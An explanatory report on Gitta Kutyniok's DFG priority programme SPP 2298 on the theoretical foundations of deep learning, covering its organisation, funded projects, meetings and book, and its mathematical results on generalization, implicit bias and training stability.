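# Gitta Kutyniok and the German priority programme on the theoretical foundations of deep learning

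## What is the programme, and what does Kutyniok do as its coordinator?

"Theoretical Foundations of Deep Learning" is a six-year research programme in which mathematicians, statisticians and computer scientists in Germany study why neural networks work and when they fail. The Deutsche Forschungsgemeinschaft (DFG), Germany's main public research funder, funds it as priority programme (*Schwerpunktprogramm*, or SPP) 2298. Deep learning is the training of neural networks with many layers, the technique behind most of today's artificial intelligence (AI).

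The programme's main coordinator is Gitta Kutyniok, a mathematician who came to neural networks from imaging and applied harmonic analysis, the study of how to break signals and images into simple building blocks. According to her *Curriculum Vitae of Gitta Kutyniok* (2025), she held the Einstein Chair in mathematics at TU Berlin from 2011 to September 2020, then moved to LMU Munich, where she holds the Bavarian AI Chair for Mathematical Foundations of Artificial Intelligence. She also coordinated an earlier DFG priority programme from 2015 to 2021, according to a shorter *Curriculum Vitae of Gitta Kutyniok*. That programme was on compressed sensing, a set of methods for recovering a signal from few measurements.

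### How a priority programme works

A group of researchers proposes a theme, and the DFG's Senate decides once a year which themes to adopt. The DFG then issues an open call, and as a rule any researcher with a doctorate who works at an institution in Germany may propose a project. According to the DFG's *Priority Programmes*, a programme usually has at most 30 individual projects and runs for a maximum of six years, split into two three-year periods. Each period has its own open call and review (Krückeberg, 2025, *Priority Programme / Schwerpunktprogramm (SPP)*), so a group funded in the first period has to compete again for the second.

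In the priority programme, each project leader applies for a separate grant and works at their own university, and the funding stops when the programme ends. The projects share a theme, some meetings and a coordinator. An institute, by contrast, usually has a building, permanent staff and a director who can move people from one question to another.

The DFG (2020) announced SPP 2298 on 26 May 2020 as one of 14 new programmes that its Senate had chosen from 49 proposals. The 14 were to receive about €85 million over their first three years, an average of roughly €6 million each. Jung (2020), in *Prof. Dr. Kutyniok coordinates new DFG priority program on artificial neural networks*, put the deep learning programme's share at about €8.5 million. That is above the average even if her figure includes the 22% that the DFG adds for indirect costs.

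Kutyniok was still in Berlin when the Senate decided, and she remained coordinator after moving to Munich. The programme started in 2021, but some projects began later. In *SPP 2298*, the University of Münster dates its part from January 2022 to December 2024. In its call for the second and last period, *Priority Programme “Theoretical Foundations of Deep Learning” (SPP 2298)*, the DFG set a deadline of 1 December 2023 and expected to decide in the summer of 2024.

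Sources disagree about when the programme ends. In her 2025 CV, Kutyniok dates the programme 2021–2027 but her second coordination grant 2025–2028. Ruhr University Bochum, in *Projects*, gives 2020–2026, which looks like six years counted from the Senate's decision. The Zuse Institute Berlin, in *Theoretical Foundations of Deep Learning*, marks the programme as completed and gives May 2020 to May 2023, which leaves out the second period. The DFG's own record, *SPP 2298*, gives only "since 2021". The grant dates are probably the best guide, and they point to an end in 2027 or 2028. The programme was still active in 2026, when it scheduled a summer school, *Theoretical Foundations of Deep Learning*, for 5–8 October.

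### The problem

A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers. Its smallest part, the artificial neuron, takes inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$, multiplies each by a weight $w_i$, adds up the results, subtracts a constant $b$ and passes the total through a fixed function $\rho$:

$$f(x_1,\dots,x_n) = \rho\left(\sum_{i=1}^n x_i w_i - b\right)$$

The most common choice of $\rho$ leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The neurons form layers, and each layer passes its outputs to the next. Training adjusts the weights and constants until the network's outputs are close to the known answers for a set of examples.

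Each of these steps is understood, but nobody has a general theory of what they produce. In its second call, the DFG describes most research on deep networks as "empirically driven", meaning that people try a design, keep it if it works, and often cannot explain why it did. It adds that in some important cases the methods "dramatically fail under small perturbations". For instance, an image classifier may change its answer after a change to the picture that a person would hardly notice.

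Kutyniok has argued for years that deep learning needs a theoretical foundation. In *The Mathematics of Deep Learning*, a talk from her time at TU Berlin, she called the research "empirically driven" and said a comprehensive foundation was "still missing". Her fullest statement is *The Mathematics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a survey based on her lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians. It recalls a 2017 speech by Ali Rahimi of Google, who said while accepting a prize at the field's main conference that "machine learning has become a form of alchemy". His remark set off a heated argument over how much theory existed and whether the field needed any. Without theory, Kutyniok writes, researchers lose time searching for a suitable network design, train it by delicate trial and error, and have no error bounds for the result.

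An error bound is a proven limit on how wrong a method can be. An engineer who computes the load on a bridge can usually say how far the computed value may be from the true one. For neural networks, "we have no error estimate", Kutyniok said in an interview with her university, LMU Munich (*Understanding how machines learn*, 2021). She said in the same interview that she aims to make networks "more secure, more robust". Her standard example of the danger is an autonomous car that makes an entirely wrong decision because someone has put a few stickers on a traffic sign.

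She later put more emphasis on reliability and the law. In a 2023 talk, *The Modern Mathematics of Artificial Intelligence*, she named the lack of reliability as a major drawback of AI and called a mathematical foundation "crucial" for that reason. In *How Can Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Be Ensured?*, an essay of February 2024, she adds that regulators need mathematics too, because without a formal definition of a phrase such as "right to explanation", companies can interpret it to suit their business and no automated check can establish whether a system complies. She also wants theory to identify what networks cannot do. She notes that for some problems, no training algorithm on digital hardware can guarantee a given accuracy.

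In the survey, Kutyniok calls it "evident" that only a profound mathematical approach can deal with failures like the one with the traffic sign, but she doesn't argue the point further. This is the weakest step in the argument, since engineers can also find failures by testing and repair them one at a time. However, a proof can cover a whole set of inputs, while tests cover only the ones somebody thought to try. That is a good reason to want the theory where a mistake could kill someone, but it doesn't show that the theory is achievable for networks of practical size.

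### Three viewpoints

The DFG divides the programme's work into a statistical, an applications and a mathematical viewpoint.

From the statistical viewpoint, training a network is a problem of learning from a sample. The central term is generalization: how well a trained network performs on data that it was not trained on. A network that has learned from the X-rays of one group of patients generalizes if it also reads the X-rays of new patients correctly. Kutyniok shows how the total error splits into parts that researchers can study separately. Write $\mathcal{R}$ for a network's error over all possible inputs, $\widehat{\mathcal{R}}$ for its average error on the training examples and $\Phi^0$ for the trained network. Then

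$$\mathcal{R}(\Phi^0) \le \left[\widehat{\mathcal{R}}(\Phi^0) - \inf_{\Phi}\widehat{\mathcal{R}}(\Phi)\right] + 2\sup_{\Phi}\left|\mathcal{R}(\Phi) - \widehat{\mathcal{R}}(\Phi)\right| + \inf_{\Phi}\mathcal{R}(\Phi)$$

where $\Phi$ ranges over all networks of the chosen design. The bracket is the optimisation error, the amount by which training missed the best fit to the examples. The middle term is the generalization error, the largest gap between performance on the examples and performance overall. The last term is the approximation error, which remains even for the best network of that design. Work on this last term goes by the name of expressivity, and in 2022 Kutyniok judged it the richest of these areas in results. Generalization she thought perhaps the least explored, and maybe the hardest.

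The applications viewpoint concerns what happens when people rely on a network, and the DFG names four topics under it:

- Safety is the avoidance of harm, such as an accident with an autonomous vehicle.
- Robustness is the property that small changes to the input cause only small changes in the output. The car that misreads a sign with stickers on it lacks robustness.
- Interpretability, or explainability, is the extent to which people can understand why a model gives its output. One common method gives each pixel of a picture a score for how much it mattered to the decision.
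- Fairness is the absence of unjustified differences in how a system treats people, for example when a hiring tool rates equally good applicants differently by sex.

The mathematical viewpoint is instead about using deep learning to solve older mathematical problems, mainly of two kinds. One is the inverse problem, which means recovering an unknown, such as an image, from indirect and noisy measurements. In computed tomography (CT), for example, a scanner measures how X-rays weaken as they pass through the body, and a computer reconstructs an image of the inside. In symbols, one knows the measurements $g$ and the measuring process $K$ and looks for the image $f$ with $Kf = g$. Many different images may fit the data about equally well, especially if the scanner cannot reach every angle. The classical remedy is regularization, which uses prior knowledge about the solution to make the problem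 stable. The computer looks for an image that fits the data and also has features expected of real images, such as clean edges. Kutyniok considers this field particularly suitable for methods that learn from examples, because nobody has an exact mathematical model of what an image is.

A partial differential equation (PDE) relates a function of several variables to its rates of change. The heat equation, for example, links how fast each point of a metal plate warms or cools to the temperatures around it. Mathematicians were slower to use neural networks for PDEs, because a PDE is already an exact model and it was not obvious what learning could add. Interest grew from about 2017, when networks began to look useful for equations with very many variables. On a grid with ten points per variable, two variables need a hundred points and twenty variables need $10^{20}$, far too many for any computer.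 Researchers call this growth the curse of dimensionality. A network does not need such a grid. It can learn to satisfy the equation directly, through training that penalises it wherever its output violates the equation.

Kutyniok ends the survey with seven open problems that span these viewpoints. They include why large networks do not simply memorise their training data, and whether networks can replace specialised numerical algorithms in the natural sciences.

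Under the second call, the DFG may not fund projects that only apply existing deep learning methods or develop them further without theoretical foundations. For example, a proof of when a network for reading X-rays can be trusted would qualify, but a better network would not qualify by itself.

### The coordinator's work

Kutyniok receives a separate grant for running the programme. The DFG describes mostly practical work in its record of that grant, *Coordination Funds*. She organises annual conferences, workshops, short tutorials and winter schools, and coordinates the choice and invitation of visiting professors and fellows. She provides a website, a newsletter and a preprint server, where researchers can post papers before a journal accepts them. She is also responsible for publicity and for measures to support early-career and female researchers. In 2021 she told LMU Munich that she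 hoped the programme would contribute to "something like community building", and most of these tasks serve that purpose.

She also answers to the DFG for the whole programme. Under the DFG's *Guidelines Priority Programme* (2025), a coordinator guides the programme towards its objectives, advises project leaders, submits a progress report when the projects come up for renewal and is responsible for the final report. These current rules may differ in detail from those of 2020, because the DFG announced changes to the coordinator's role in *New Features of the Priority Programmes* that apply to programmes proposed from October 2023 on. The final report is due within three months of the end of the coordination grant, according to the *Template for a Final Report for a Coordinated Programme* (2023). It must cover every project, including those that lost their funding after the first period,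 and mention findings that contradict the programme's initial hypotheses.

Kutyniok does not decide which projects are funded. For the second period, the DFG planned a video meeting of a confidential international review panel, for which applicants also prepared posters. Kutyniok told applicants about the format and the deadline, and a coordinator also serves as the panel's contact person. This separation matters because she is an applicant herself, as are the four other professors on the coordination team, who all have their own projects in the DFG's record.

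MATH+ named those four in 2020 in *DFG Approved Priority Program (SPP) “Theoretical Foundations of Deep Learning”*: Martin Burger (then at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg), Matthias Hein (University of Tübingen), Sebastian Pokutta (TU Berlin and the Zuse Institute Berlin) and Ingo Steinwart (University of Stuttgart). Their specialities match the programme's themes fairly well. Burger works on inverse problems and PDEs, Hein on robust and explainable machine learning, Pokutta on optimisation and Steinwart on the mathematics of machine learning.

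The DFG names Kutyniok as the programme's spokesperson and as the applicant for its coordination grant, but the bookseller Akademibokhandeln calls Christopher Bülte "the coordinator" of SPP 2298 in the editors' biographies for a 2026 book from the programme. Bülte is a doctoral student of Kutyniok's who joined her chair in March 2024, almost four years after the Senate approved the programme, so his title most likely refers to the day-to-day organisation. Laura Thesing, a postdoctoral researcher at the chair, had a similar post before him, and an older LMU Munich contact page listed her under "Coordination".

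## Which projects, meetings and publications has it brought together?

The programme funded 23 research projects in its first period, and its original website has summaries of nearly all of them. Most fit fairly clearly under one of the DFG's three viewpoints, though some belong to two.

### Projects on training and generalization

Marius Kloft set out to explain why neural networks often generalize well even though classical learning theory doesn't guarantee that they will. The theory guarantees that a method generalizes if the set of functions it can learn is simple compared with the number of training examples, but neural networks can represent an enormous variety of functions. Kloft hypothesized that real data have enough structure to keep a network from learning something arbitrary, whereas many researchers look for the explanation in the training procedure. He planned to test his hypothesis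 with experiments and to derive error bounds that depend on the structure of the data.

Ingo Steinwart studies how networks are trained. The standard method is gradient descent, which changes the weights a little at a time in the direction that most reduces the error on the training examples. This produces a long sequence of networks, and Steinwart wants to know whether any of them provably generalizes well.

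Marc Pfetsch and Sebastian Pokutta are developing methods that find the best solution when training a neural network. Gradient descent may end at a solution that is better than its neighbours but far from the best one, and usually nobody can tell how far. With the new methods, researchers could compare ordinary training with the best solution, though probably only for small networks, because exact methods tend to be slow.

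### Projects on safety and robustness

Only two first-period projects are mainly about the applications viewpoint, and both concern robustness. Stephan Günnemann works on graph neural networks, which process data made up of objects and their connections, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule or the members of a social network. Changing a few connections can make such a model's prediction wrong. Günnemann aims to certify predictions by proving that no change within a stated set can alter them. For example, a certificate for a fraud detector might guarantee that adding any five connections would not change how it classifies an account.

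Matthias Hein's project brings together two problems that researchers had treated separately. The first is adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to an input chosen to cause the largest possible error. The second is inputs unlike anything in the training data, such as a photograph of a dog given to a network that sorts traffic signs. The network should flag the photograph as unfamiliar, but it may classify it as a sign with high confidence. Hein argues that the problems are linked and that networks will probably withstand unfamiliar kinds of attack only if researchers solve both together.

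Fairness is one of the DFG's four topics under this viewpoint, but no project title from either period contains the word. Martin Burger and Gitta Kutyniok promise a "fair comparison" in the summary of their joint project, but they mean a fair test of different methods for reconstructing images. A project can deal with fairness without naming it in the title, but it seems that nobody received a grant mainly to study it.

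### Projects on inverse problems

Reinhard Heckel and Felix Krahmer study networks that turn measurements directly into images. Manufacturers already use neural networks in some CT scanners, but theory cannot yet explain why the networks work so well, or how many and what kind of training examples they need. Heckel and Krahmer also want to find out how sensitive the images are to small disturbances in the measurements.

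Burger and Michael Möller concentrate on that last problem. Classical regularization guarantees that the image depends continuously on the measurements, so a little noise cannot produce a completely different picture. Neural networks largely lack this guarantee. Burger and Möller planned to establish it first for images with a fixed number of pixels and then for images treated as continuous functions, with tests on blurred pictures and CT scans.

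### Equations with very many variables

Most of the PDE projects are about the curse of dimensionality: the number of points in a grid grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 10 points per axis, a problem in 100 dimensions needs $10^{100}$ points, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Even a computer a thousand times as fast can handle only three more dimensions.

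Such problems are not exotic. The value of a financial contract may depend on the prices of 100 shares, and each price is a dimension. A neural network overcomes the curse if the number of parameters it needs grows only moderately with the dimension. Mathematicians usually ask for a bound of the form

$$\text{number of parameters} \le C\, d^{\,p}\, \varepsilon^{-q}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the error that one is willing to accept and the constants $C$, $p$ and $q$ do not depend on $d$ or $\varepsilon$. If $C = 1$ and $p = q = 2$, for instance, a million parameters are enough for 100 dimensions and an error of 0.1.

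Martin Hutzenthaler and Thomas Kruse set out to prove for the first time that neural networks overcome the curse of dimensionality for two classes of nonlinear PDEs. Simulations had suggested that networks could handle such equations, and mathematicians had already proved this for some other classes. The first class comes from stochastic control, the study of how to make good decisions over time when chance affects the outcome. Kleinberg (2024), in *Deep Neural Networks Overcome the Curse of Dimensionality for Stochastic Control Problems*, gives the example of a robot that has to reach a target in a cluttered environment, where each action affects its position and its later decisions. The second class consists of semilinear Poisson equations, which can describe, for example, the steady temperature inside a body with a fixed surface temperature that produces heat at a rate depending on how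 hot it is.

A bound on the number of parameters shows that a small enough network exists, but training may not find it. In experiments with PDEs, the error often stops falling, although networks can in theory represent the solution more accurately. Martin Eigel and Lars Grasedyck want to address this gap by building knowledge of the physics into the network's design. They also want to combine neural networks with tensor networks, which break a huge table of numbers into many small ones and are easier to analyse.

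Lars Grüne is looking for the control problems in which neural networks can avoid the curse. They can't always do so. For general functions of many variables, networks suffer from the same exponential growth as grids, as Grüne (2025), in *Can neural networks solve high dimensional optimal feedback control problems?*, points out. A network therefore helps only if the function has a favourable structure. In Grüne's problems this is the value function $V$, which assigns to every state $x$ of a system the best result that a controller can achieve from there. One favourable structure is a sum

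$$V(x) = \sum_j V_j(z_j)$$

in which each $z_j$ contains only a few of the variables. If 100 variables split into 50 pairs, then 50 small grids of 100 points each can replace the grid with $10^{100}$ points, which makes 5,000 points in all. For a related type of function, Grüne had already shown that a suitable sum exists when the parts of the system influence each other weakly enough. His project was meant to extend this to general control problems and to supply network designs and training methods for them.

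Martin Frank's project uses a neural network to replace part of the calculation in solving the Boltzmann equation, which describes a gas by how many particles have each position and velocity. Such a network could easily give physically impossible results, so Frank's group restricts it to convex functions, which curve upwards like a bowl. With this restriction they can prove that the computed gas keeps certain properties of a real one, such as the right behaviour of entropy.

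### What changed in the second period

As of June 2025, the programme's website gave figures of 23 projects, 34 principal investigators and 24 universities. The University of Bayreuth used the same figures when it announced the extension of Grüne's project. These figures probably describe the first period, because the original project list has 23 entries and almost the same number of leaders.

The DFG currently lists 33 entries. Its list is longer because it covers both periods and includes Kutyniok's coordination grant. The other 32 entries are the original 23 projects, eight of them with a new title, and nine additions. The eight new titles give some idea of how the research moved on:

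| Leaders | First-period subject | Current subject |
|---|---|---|
| Montúfar | Combinatorial and implicit approaches to deep learning | The same, as "Phase II" |
| Grüne | Control without the curse of dimensionality | The same, for systems in which distant parts affect each other little |
| Heckel and Krahmer | Inverse problems: expressivity, generalization, robustness | Inverse problems: generalization, robustness, uncertainty |
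| Burger and Möller | Supervised learning for inverse problems | Uncertainty-aware learning for inverse problems |
| Fornasier and Rauhut | Implicit bias and low-complexity networks | Implicit bias in adversarial training |
| Ghoshdastidar | Learning from unlabelled or partly labelled data | Learning from partly labelled data with graph neural networks |
| Kloft | The role of data structure in generalization | Detection of anomalies |
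| Steidl (probably) | Invertible networks for inverse problems | Generative models for inverse problems |

Implicit bias is the tendency of a training method to reach one kind of solution among the many that fit the data equally well. Massimo Fornasier and Holger Rauhut now study it in adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered to mislead it. The DFG doesn't name a leader for the project on generative models, but the subject is close to that of Gabriele Steidl's earlier project. Kloft made the biggest change. He had suggested that the second period might extend his work on data structure to other types of network, but the title of his current project is about detecting unusual data. We can't tell from this change whether his hypothesis failed.

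The DFG lists fifteen projects under their old titles without showing which of them continued. Some have probably ended. Philipp Hennig, for instance, has both his first-period project and a new one on the list.

The additions brought in 12 leaders who had no project in the first period, as well as several new subjects. Johannes Lederer works on diffusion models, which generate an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. He hopes to make them faster with sparse networks, in which most weights are zero. Holger Boche and Kutyniok study spiking neural networks, whose neurons exchange brief pulses, much as nerve cells do. These may use far less energy than conventional networks. Evelyn Herberg, Markus Reiß and Jakob Zech work on operator learning for control problems, in which a network takes in a whole function and returns another. For example, it might take in the current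 temperatures across a metal plate and predict those an hour later.

Robustness and reliability also received more attention. Leon Bungert and Leo Schwinn received funding for geometric methods against adversarial perturbations, and Aleksandar Bojchevski for guarantees about the uncertainty of graph neural networks. Erich Kobler and Sebastian Neumayer work on robust and interpretable methods for medical images.

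No project title mentions large language models or the transformer, the network design behind them, even though second-period proposals were due a year after the release of ChatGPT. Some of the more general theory may still apply to language models, which have also come up at meetings connected with the programme.

### Meetings and a thesis prize

The programme planned an online kick-off meeting for 18 January 2022, with three minutes for each group to present its project, according to SPP 2298's *Virtual Kick-off Meeting*. A workshop in Bayreuth followed in May for groups working on PDEs and control. The schedule from the University of Bayreuth (2022) allowed 45 minutes of free discussion after each 45-minute talk.

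The programme also held annual meetings in Tutzing, near Munich, in November 2022 and November 2024. At the second, on 12 November, Kutyniok presented the programme's Best Thesis Award to Adrian Riekert of the University of Münster. According to Mathematics Münster's *Best thesis award for Adrian Riekert* (2024), the prize is €2,000 for research. Riekert's dissertation mathematically analyses gradient methods, and the selection committee praised its potential to advance understanding of training, "which is at the heart of deep learning". His supervisor, Arnulf Jentzen, leads one of the PDE projects, so the prize went to someone close to the programme, although the committee was international. The programme advertised another round in May 2025.

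Krahmer and Rauhut organised a smaller workshop on generalization for 19–21 February 2025 at Raitenhaslach, a Technical University of Munich (TUM) study centre in the Bavarian town of Burghausen. According to TUM's *Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, all three keynote speakers were from universities abroad, and members of the programme's research groups had priority for places.

The programme chose Raitenhaslach again for its summer school for doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers on 5–8 October 2026. The school's stated aims were to teach young researchers a broad range of theory and to encourage collaboration between projects. Participants needed no prior knowledge and could present their own work as posters. Grüne was to teach high-dimensional control, Johannes Schmidt-Hieber generalization bounds, and Christian Wald generative models. Schwinn was to lecture on testing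 the robustness of systems ranging from image classifiers to large language models.

The largest event was the Conference on Mathematics of Machine Learning at TU Hamburg on 22–25 September 2025, which the programme supported but did not run. It was held to discuss how theory and experiment interact and where the gaps between them lie. More than 190 scientists took part, according to TU Hamburg's *Closing of Conference on Mathematics of Machine Learning 2025* (2025), and diffusion models and large language models were central topics. Kutyniok spoke about current AI's limits in reliability and energy use.

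Later reports confirm that the Hamburg conference and the 2024 meeting in Tutzing took place. There seem to be only announcements for the two events in Raitenhaslach, though there is no sign that the organisers cancelled either.

### The book

The programme's main joint publication is a 752-page book, *Theoretical Foundations of Deep Learning*. The five professors of the coordination team edited it with Christopher Bülte. The bookseller Bookswagon lists Springer's publication date as 22 July 2026. The book's 25 chapters are divided into three parts that follow the programme's viewpoints. Twelve cover expressivity, optimisation and generalization, six cover safety, robustness, interpretability and fairness, and seven cover inverse problems and PDEs.

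Many chapters correspond to funded projects. The chapter on graph neural networks has the same title as Günnemann's project, and others cover Grüne's control problems and the Boltzmann equation. The book is therefore probably the fullest public account of the groups' work, though the groups wrote it themselves.

The applications part is the thinnest. Four of its six chapter titles refer to robustness or explainability. The other two chapters are about boosting, which combines many weak predictors into a strong one, and learning from data with mixed kinds of noise. No chapter title mentions fairness, although the part's title does.

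### Has it built a community?

Kutyniok hoped in 2021 that the programme would help build a community, and there are signs that it has. Roughly half of the first-period projects have two leaders, sometimes in different cities. For example, TUM lists a project led by Christian Kühn in Munich and Maximilian Engel of the Free University of Berlin. The five early-career researchers who organised the 2026 summer school came from five institutions and may well go on to work together. They included Bülte from Munich, Samira Kabri from Hamburg and Mario Sperl from Bayreuth. The joint book and the 12 new project leaders are further signs of a community.

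Part of the network existed before the programme began. MATH+, a Berlin research cluster, wrote in 2020 that a small number of German groups, including those of Kutyniok and Pokutta, had already won international recognition for their theory of neural networks. Steinwart was an invited speaker at a meeting on deep learning theory in Leipzig in March 2019 (Maurer, 2019, *March 27-29, 2019 Deep Learning Theory Kickoff Meeting with Prof. Steinwart*). Kutyniok and Rauhut had been involved in the earlier priority programme on compressed sensing. With Robert Kunsch, they edited its volume of results, *Compressed Sensing in Information Processing* (2022), which already included work on deep learning.

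Other funders supported similar work at the same time. The Hamburg conference belongs to a series that began in Bielefeld in 2021, and an EU-funded project helped to organise that first conference, according to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects. The same project ran a seminar with more than 150 talks. In January 2025, three weeks before the planned workshop on generalization, the European AI network ELLIS held a week-long workshop on closely related questions at the Oberwolfach research institute, as described in ELLIS's *Exploring Overparametrization, Regularization, and Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2025).

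Researchers also move between these funders. Riekert wrote his prize-winning thesis at a separately funded research cluster in Münster. MATH+ describes a mathematician who wrote his doctorate on neural networks in one of its projects and then joined Guido Montúfar's project in the priority programme. It would be hard to credit his work to a single funder.

The programme has probably strengthened contacts between German groups, but nobody knows how many of those contacts would have formed without it. A study could estimate this by counting how often the project leaders published together before and after 2021 and comparing them with similar researchers who had no grant. There appears to be no published study of this kind, nor any other independent evaluation of the programme. The DFG's review panel was meant to judge the proposals for the second period, not the programme as a whole.

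## What has it shown about training and generalization?

The generalization gap is the difference between a network's error on the examples it learned from (training error) and its error on new data of the same kind (test error). Nobody can test a network on every possible input, so theorists try to prove a limit on how large the gap can be.

The classical way to find one is to measure how many functions the model could have learned. If there are $M$ of them and $N$ independent training examples, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the gap in the share of wrong answers is at most

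$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln M + \ln(1/\delta)}{2N}}$$

for all $M$ functions at once. A network with a million weights, each stored in 32 bits, can represent up to $2^{32{,}000{,}000}$ functions. With 50,000 training images, the limit comes to about 15. Since a share of wrong answers can never exceed 1, this is useless.

Subtler measures of size than counting face the same difficulty. Large networks can reach zero training error even on randomly labelled images, where their test error is no better than guessing. A bound that depends only on what the network could learn has to allow for this case, so it can't guarantee anything better when the labels are correct.

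A network with more weights than training examples can usually fit the examples in infinitely many ways. Chemnitz, Engel and colleagues (2026) make this precise in *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks*. For $D$ weights and $N$ examples with one output each, the perfect fits form a smooth surface of dimension $D-N$, provided that any exist and the data are not exceptional. In the example above, the surface has 950,000 dimensions. The training error is zero everywhere on it, but the test error varies, so how well the network generalizes depends greatly on where on the surface training ends.

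### Implicit bias

Much of the programme's work on this question concerns implicit bias, which a model with two weights can illustrate. Suppose the model predicts $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and its only training example has inputs 1 and 2 and the correct answer 5. Every pair of weights with $w_1 + 2w_2 = 5$ fits this example perfectly, including $(5, 0)$, $(1, 2)$ and $(0, 2.5)$.

Gradient descent on the squared error, starting from $(0, 0)$, always moves the second weight twice as far as the first because the second input is twice as large. The weights therefore move in a straight line and stop at $(1, 2)$, the solution with the smallest Euclidean length, $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$.

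The same model can also be trained by writing each weight as $w_i = u_i^2 - v_i^2$ and adjusting the $u_i$ and $v_i$ instead. It can still represent exactly the same functions. Researchers call this a two-layer diagonal linear network, because each input passes through its own weights and is combined with the others only in the final sum. If all the $u_i$ and $v_i$ start at a small value $\sqrt{\alpha}$, each $u_i$ grows at a speed proportional to its own size, and $u_2$ grows at twice the rate of $u_1$. This gives $w_2 \approx w_1^2/\alpha$, so $w_2$ almost reaches 2.5 while $w_1$ is still small. With $\alpha = 0.01$, training ends near $(0.16, 2.42)$, and with $\alpha = 0.0001$ near $(0.016, 2.492)$. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, the result approaches $(0, 2.5)$, the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values.

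Which solution is better depends on the problem. If the true answer is always 2.5 times the second input, only $(0, 2.5)$ is right for every new input. A bias toward a small sum of absolute values tends to produce sparse solutions, in which most weights are zero, so it helps when only a few inputs matter. Compressed sensing relies on the same principle.

In the programme's main project on the subject, Massimo Fornasier and Holger Rauhut set out to contribute to the "theoretical foundations of the implicit bias of gradient descent", according to TUM's summary. Others had already discovered the effect in diagonal networks. *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026) credits the two-layer case to a 2017 paper by Gunasekar and colleagues. Rauhut, Hung-Hsu Chou and Johannes Maly proved that training with infinitely small steps converges to a perfect fit whenever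 one exists. They also bounded how far the result is from the perfect fit with the smallest sum of absolute values, for networks with two or more layers.

Matt and Stöger (2025), in *Linear regression with overparameterized linear neural networks*, built on those limits and found the exact rates. For two layers, the distance from the sparse solution shrinks in proportion to $\alpha^{1-\varrho}$, where $\varrho$ is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the data. In the example above, $\varrho = 1/2$, so making $\alpha$ a hundred times smaller brought $w_1$ only ten times closer to zero. For three or more layers, the distance shrinks in proportion to $\alpha$ itself. With three layers and $\alpha = 0.0001$, $w_1$ would end near 0.0007 instead of 0.016.

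The difference seems to matter most when the data are noisy. Matt and Stöger tested their results on problems with 300 unknown weights, only five of them non-zero, and 60 measurements. With noise, $\varrho$ was close to 1, so two-layer networks approached the sparse solution very slowly. Even at $\alpha = 10^{-7}$ they did not match a method that minimises the sum of absolute values directly. Networks with three or more layers matched it from much larger starting weights. This is one of the few cases in which a theorem shows a benefit of extra layers, though only in a network that computes a linear function.

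### Large steps and flat solutions

These theorems assume infinitely small steps, which are impossible on a computer. Chemnitz and colleagues study what changes when the steps have a realistic size. Their work comes from Maximilian Engel and Christian Kühn's project and is a chapter in the programme's book, which is also the final report on the first funding period. They treat training as a dynamical system, a rule that moves a point from one position to the next, and ask where the point can come to rest.

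The simplest case is one weight $\theta$ with the loss $\tfrac{a}{2}\theta^2$. Loss is the quantity that training reduces, and $a$ is its curvature, or how steeply the valley around the minimum rises. The gradient is $a\theta$, so a step of size $\eta$ gives

$$\theta_{n+1} = \theta_n - \eta a\theta_n = (1-\eta a)\,\theta_n .$$

The weight approaches the minimum at zero only if $|1-\eta a| < 1$, which means the curvature $a$ must be below $2/\eta$. For a step size $\eta$ of 0.1, that limit is 20. With a curvature of 15, each step multiplies the weight by $-0.5$, so it changes sign each time but shrinks toward zero. With a curvature of 25, the factor is $-1.5$, so the weight still changes sign but moves further from zero with each step.

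In a network with more weights than examples, the loss is flat along the surface of perfect fits, so only the curvature across the surface matters. Chemnitz and colleagues show that gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ can settle near a perfect fit if the largest such curvature is below $2/\eta$, but not if it is above. The case of exactly $2/\eta$ remains open. They assume that perfect fits exist and form a smooth surface. Their result applies only near a given solution and doesn't predict which solution training will reach from a distant start.

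One of their examples has two weights, $a$ and $b$, whose product should be 1. If the loss is $\tfrac12(1-ab)^2$, a slight rescaling of theirs, the curvature at a perfect fit is $a^2+b^2$. With a step size of 0.5, gradient descent can settle at a fit only if the curvature there is below 4. The fit $(2.5, 0.4)$ has a curvature of 6.4, so gradient descent started right beside it moves away and ends at a flatter fit.

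The step size therefore affects which solution training reaches, which is a second kind of implicit bias. Experiments by other researchers suggest that the limit matters in practice. As a network trains, the curvature often rises to about $2/\eta$ and then stays close to that value, while the loss fluctuates but keeps falling on average. Researchers call this the edge of stability. Since many researchers associate flat minima with good generalization, Chemnitz and colleagues see a possible explanation of why larger steps often give better networks.

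Most practical training uses stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from a small random batch of examples. The factor $1-\eta a$ then changes from step to step, and stability depends on the long-run growth rate of the product of all the factors, known as the Lyapunov exponent $\lambda$. Suppose the step size is 0.1 and two equally likely batches have curvatures of 1 and 37. Ordinary gradient descent uses the average curvature, 19, and converges to the minimum. But the factors for stochastic gradient descent are 0.9 and $-2.7$, so its distance from the same minimum grows by a factor of about 1.56 per step in the long run.

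The chapter's main theorem on training covers this case for networks with many weights. A perfect fit is locally stable if $\lambda < 0$ and unstable if $\lambda > 0$. Besides the assumptions above, the theorem needs a technical condition, roughly that the effects of the batches mix rather than stay in separate directions, which a typical solution meets, according to the chapter. Working out $\lambda$ for an actual network is much harder, and Chemnitz and colleagues compare the difficulty to that of estimating such exponents in chaotic systems.

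### Two biases that conflict

In the example with $w_1 + 2w_2 = 5$, small and large steps favour different solutions. For a diagonal network with $w_i = u_i^2$ and half the squared error as its loss, the curvature at a perfect fit is $4w_1 + 16w_2$. It is highest, at 40, for $(0, 2.5)$, the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values, and lowest, at 20, for $(5, 0)$, which has the largest sum. With a step size of 0.06, gradient descent can settle only where the curvature is below about 33, so it can't settle at $(0, 2.5)$.

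*Conflicting Biases at the Edge of Stability* (2025), a paper from Kutyniok's group at LMU Munich, studies this conflict. It proves that for a diagonal network of this kind, trained on a single data point, neither the smallest-sum solution nor the flattest one has the lowest expected error on new data.

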